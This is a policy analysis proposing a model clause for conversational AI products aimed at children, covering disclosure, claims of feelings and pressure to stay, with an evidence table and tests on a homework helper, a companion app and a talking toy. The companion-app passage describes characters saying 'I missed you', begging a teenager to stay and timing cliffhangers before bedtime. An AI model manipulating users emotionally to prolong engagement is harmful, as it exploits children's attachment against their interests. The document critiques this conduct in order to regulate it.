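1. A company that offers children a machine that converses, in writing or speech, must tell them that a machine makes the words, that it has no feelings like a person's, and that the company earns money from it. The company must do this at first use, whenever a child asks what the machine is, and before any offer to sell something.
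2. In an independent test, at least 40 of 50 children in the youngest age group for which the company offers the product must be able to explain the statement. The company must publish every test.
3. The machine may play characters, but it must not lead a child to believe that a person is speaking. Neither the machine nor a character may claim to have feelings about the child.
4. When a user of any age wants to stop, the machine must not plead, blame the user or promise a reward for staying.
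5. A notice is no defence to a breach of paragraph 3 or 4.

The clause reads "no feelings like a person's" because a company might object to having to state as settled fact that no machine could feel anything.

Some of its parts have better support than others:

| Part of the clause | Evidence | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "A machine makes the words" | None from trials; for a child who doesn't know, it supplies the missing fact | That enough children need it |
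| "No feelings like a person's" | Robot experiments, mostly at ages 8 to 10 | That it works for chatbots and at other ages |
| "The company earns money" | One experiment with adults, about political persuasion | That children can use the information |
| When to make the statement | None | All of it |
| 40 of 50 children | Arithmetic shows how reliable the test is | That 80% is enough |
| No claim to feelings about the child | A month-long trial with adults that varied warmth as a whole | That these claims matter on their own |
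| No pressure to stay | A randomised experiment with adults | That children respond at least as strongly |
| A notice is no defence | Adults who know they are talking to an AI still respond to pressure and flattery | That the same is true of children |

### Testing the clause on three products

**A homework helper for ages 11 to 16.** The clause allows the Business Council's tutor to say "I think you did a great job on that answer", which is an opinion about the work, but not "I'm so proud of you". The helper can remember that a pupil struggles with fractions, because the clause doesn't limit memory. If the pupil stops doing fractions and writes that everyone at school hates her, the same rules apply, because the clause covers any machine that converses. But the most likely harm from a homework helper is a wrong answer, which the clause doesn't address. Paragraph 1 should also require the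 statement that the machine can be wrong, with a reminder beside answers that could do harm.

In a companion app for ages 13 and up, a character can no longer say "I missed you" to a 14-year-old or beg him to stay. If he gave a false age and has the adult version, paragraph 4 still protects him from the begging. The company could most easily get around the clause by putting the cliffhanger two minutes before his usual bedtime instead of after he says goodbye. Banning suspense would ruin the stories, so a lawmaker who considers this a serious problem would do better to add a time limit like California's. The clause also wouldn't prevent him from becoming very attached to a character that is kind, honest and never begs.

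A company selling a talking toy for 4-year-olds might be tempted to call it a voice assistant, because California exempts some of those. The model clause has no such exemption, so the toy has to make its statement aloud. The clause also bars the toy from saying "I love you", but it allows a doll to play a recording of those words, because the doll doesn't converse.

Paragraph 2 causes the most trouble here because most 4-year-olds probably couldn't explain that a machine has no feelings like a person's. The toy would fail the test however carefully the company worded its statement, so the clause would in effect ban such toys without any lawmaker having decided to. Lawmakers who want a ban should write one openly. If they don't want one, paragraph 2 should test, for products aimed at children under 6, whether parents understand the statement and can explain it simply to the child. The toy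 would still have to speak its own short version, and children would have to rely mainly on paragraphs 3 and 4 for protection.
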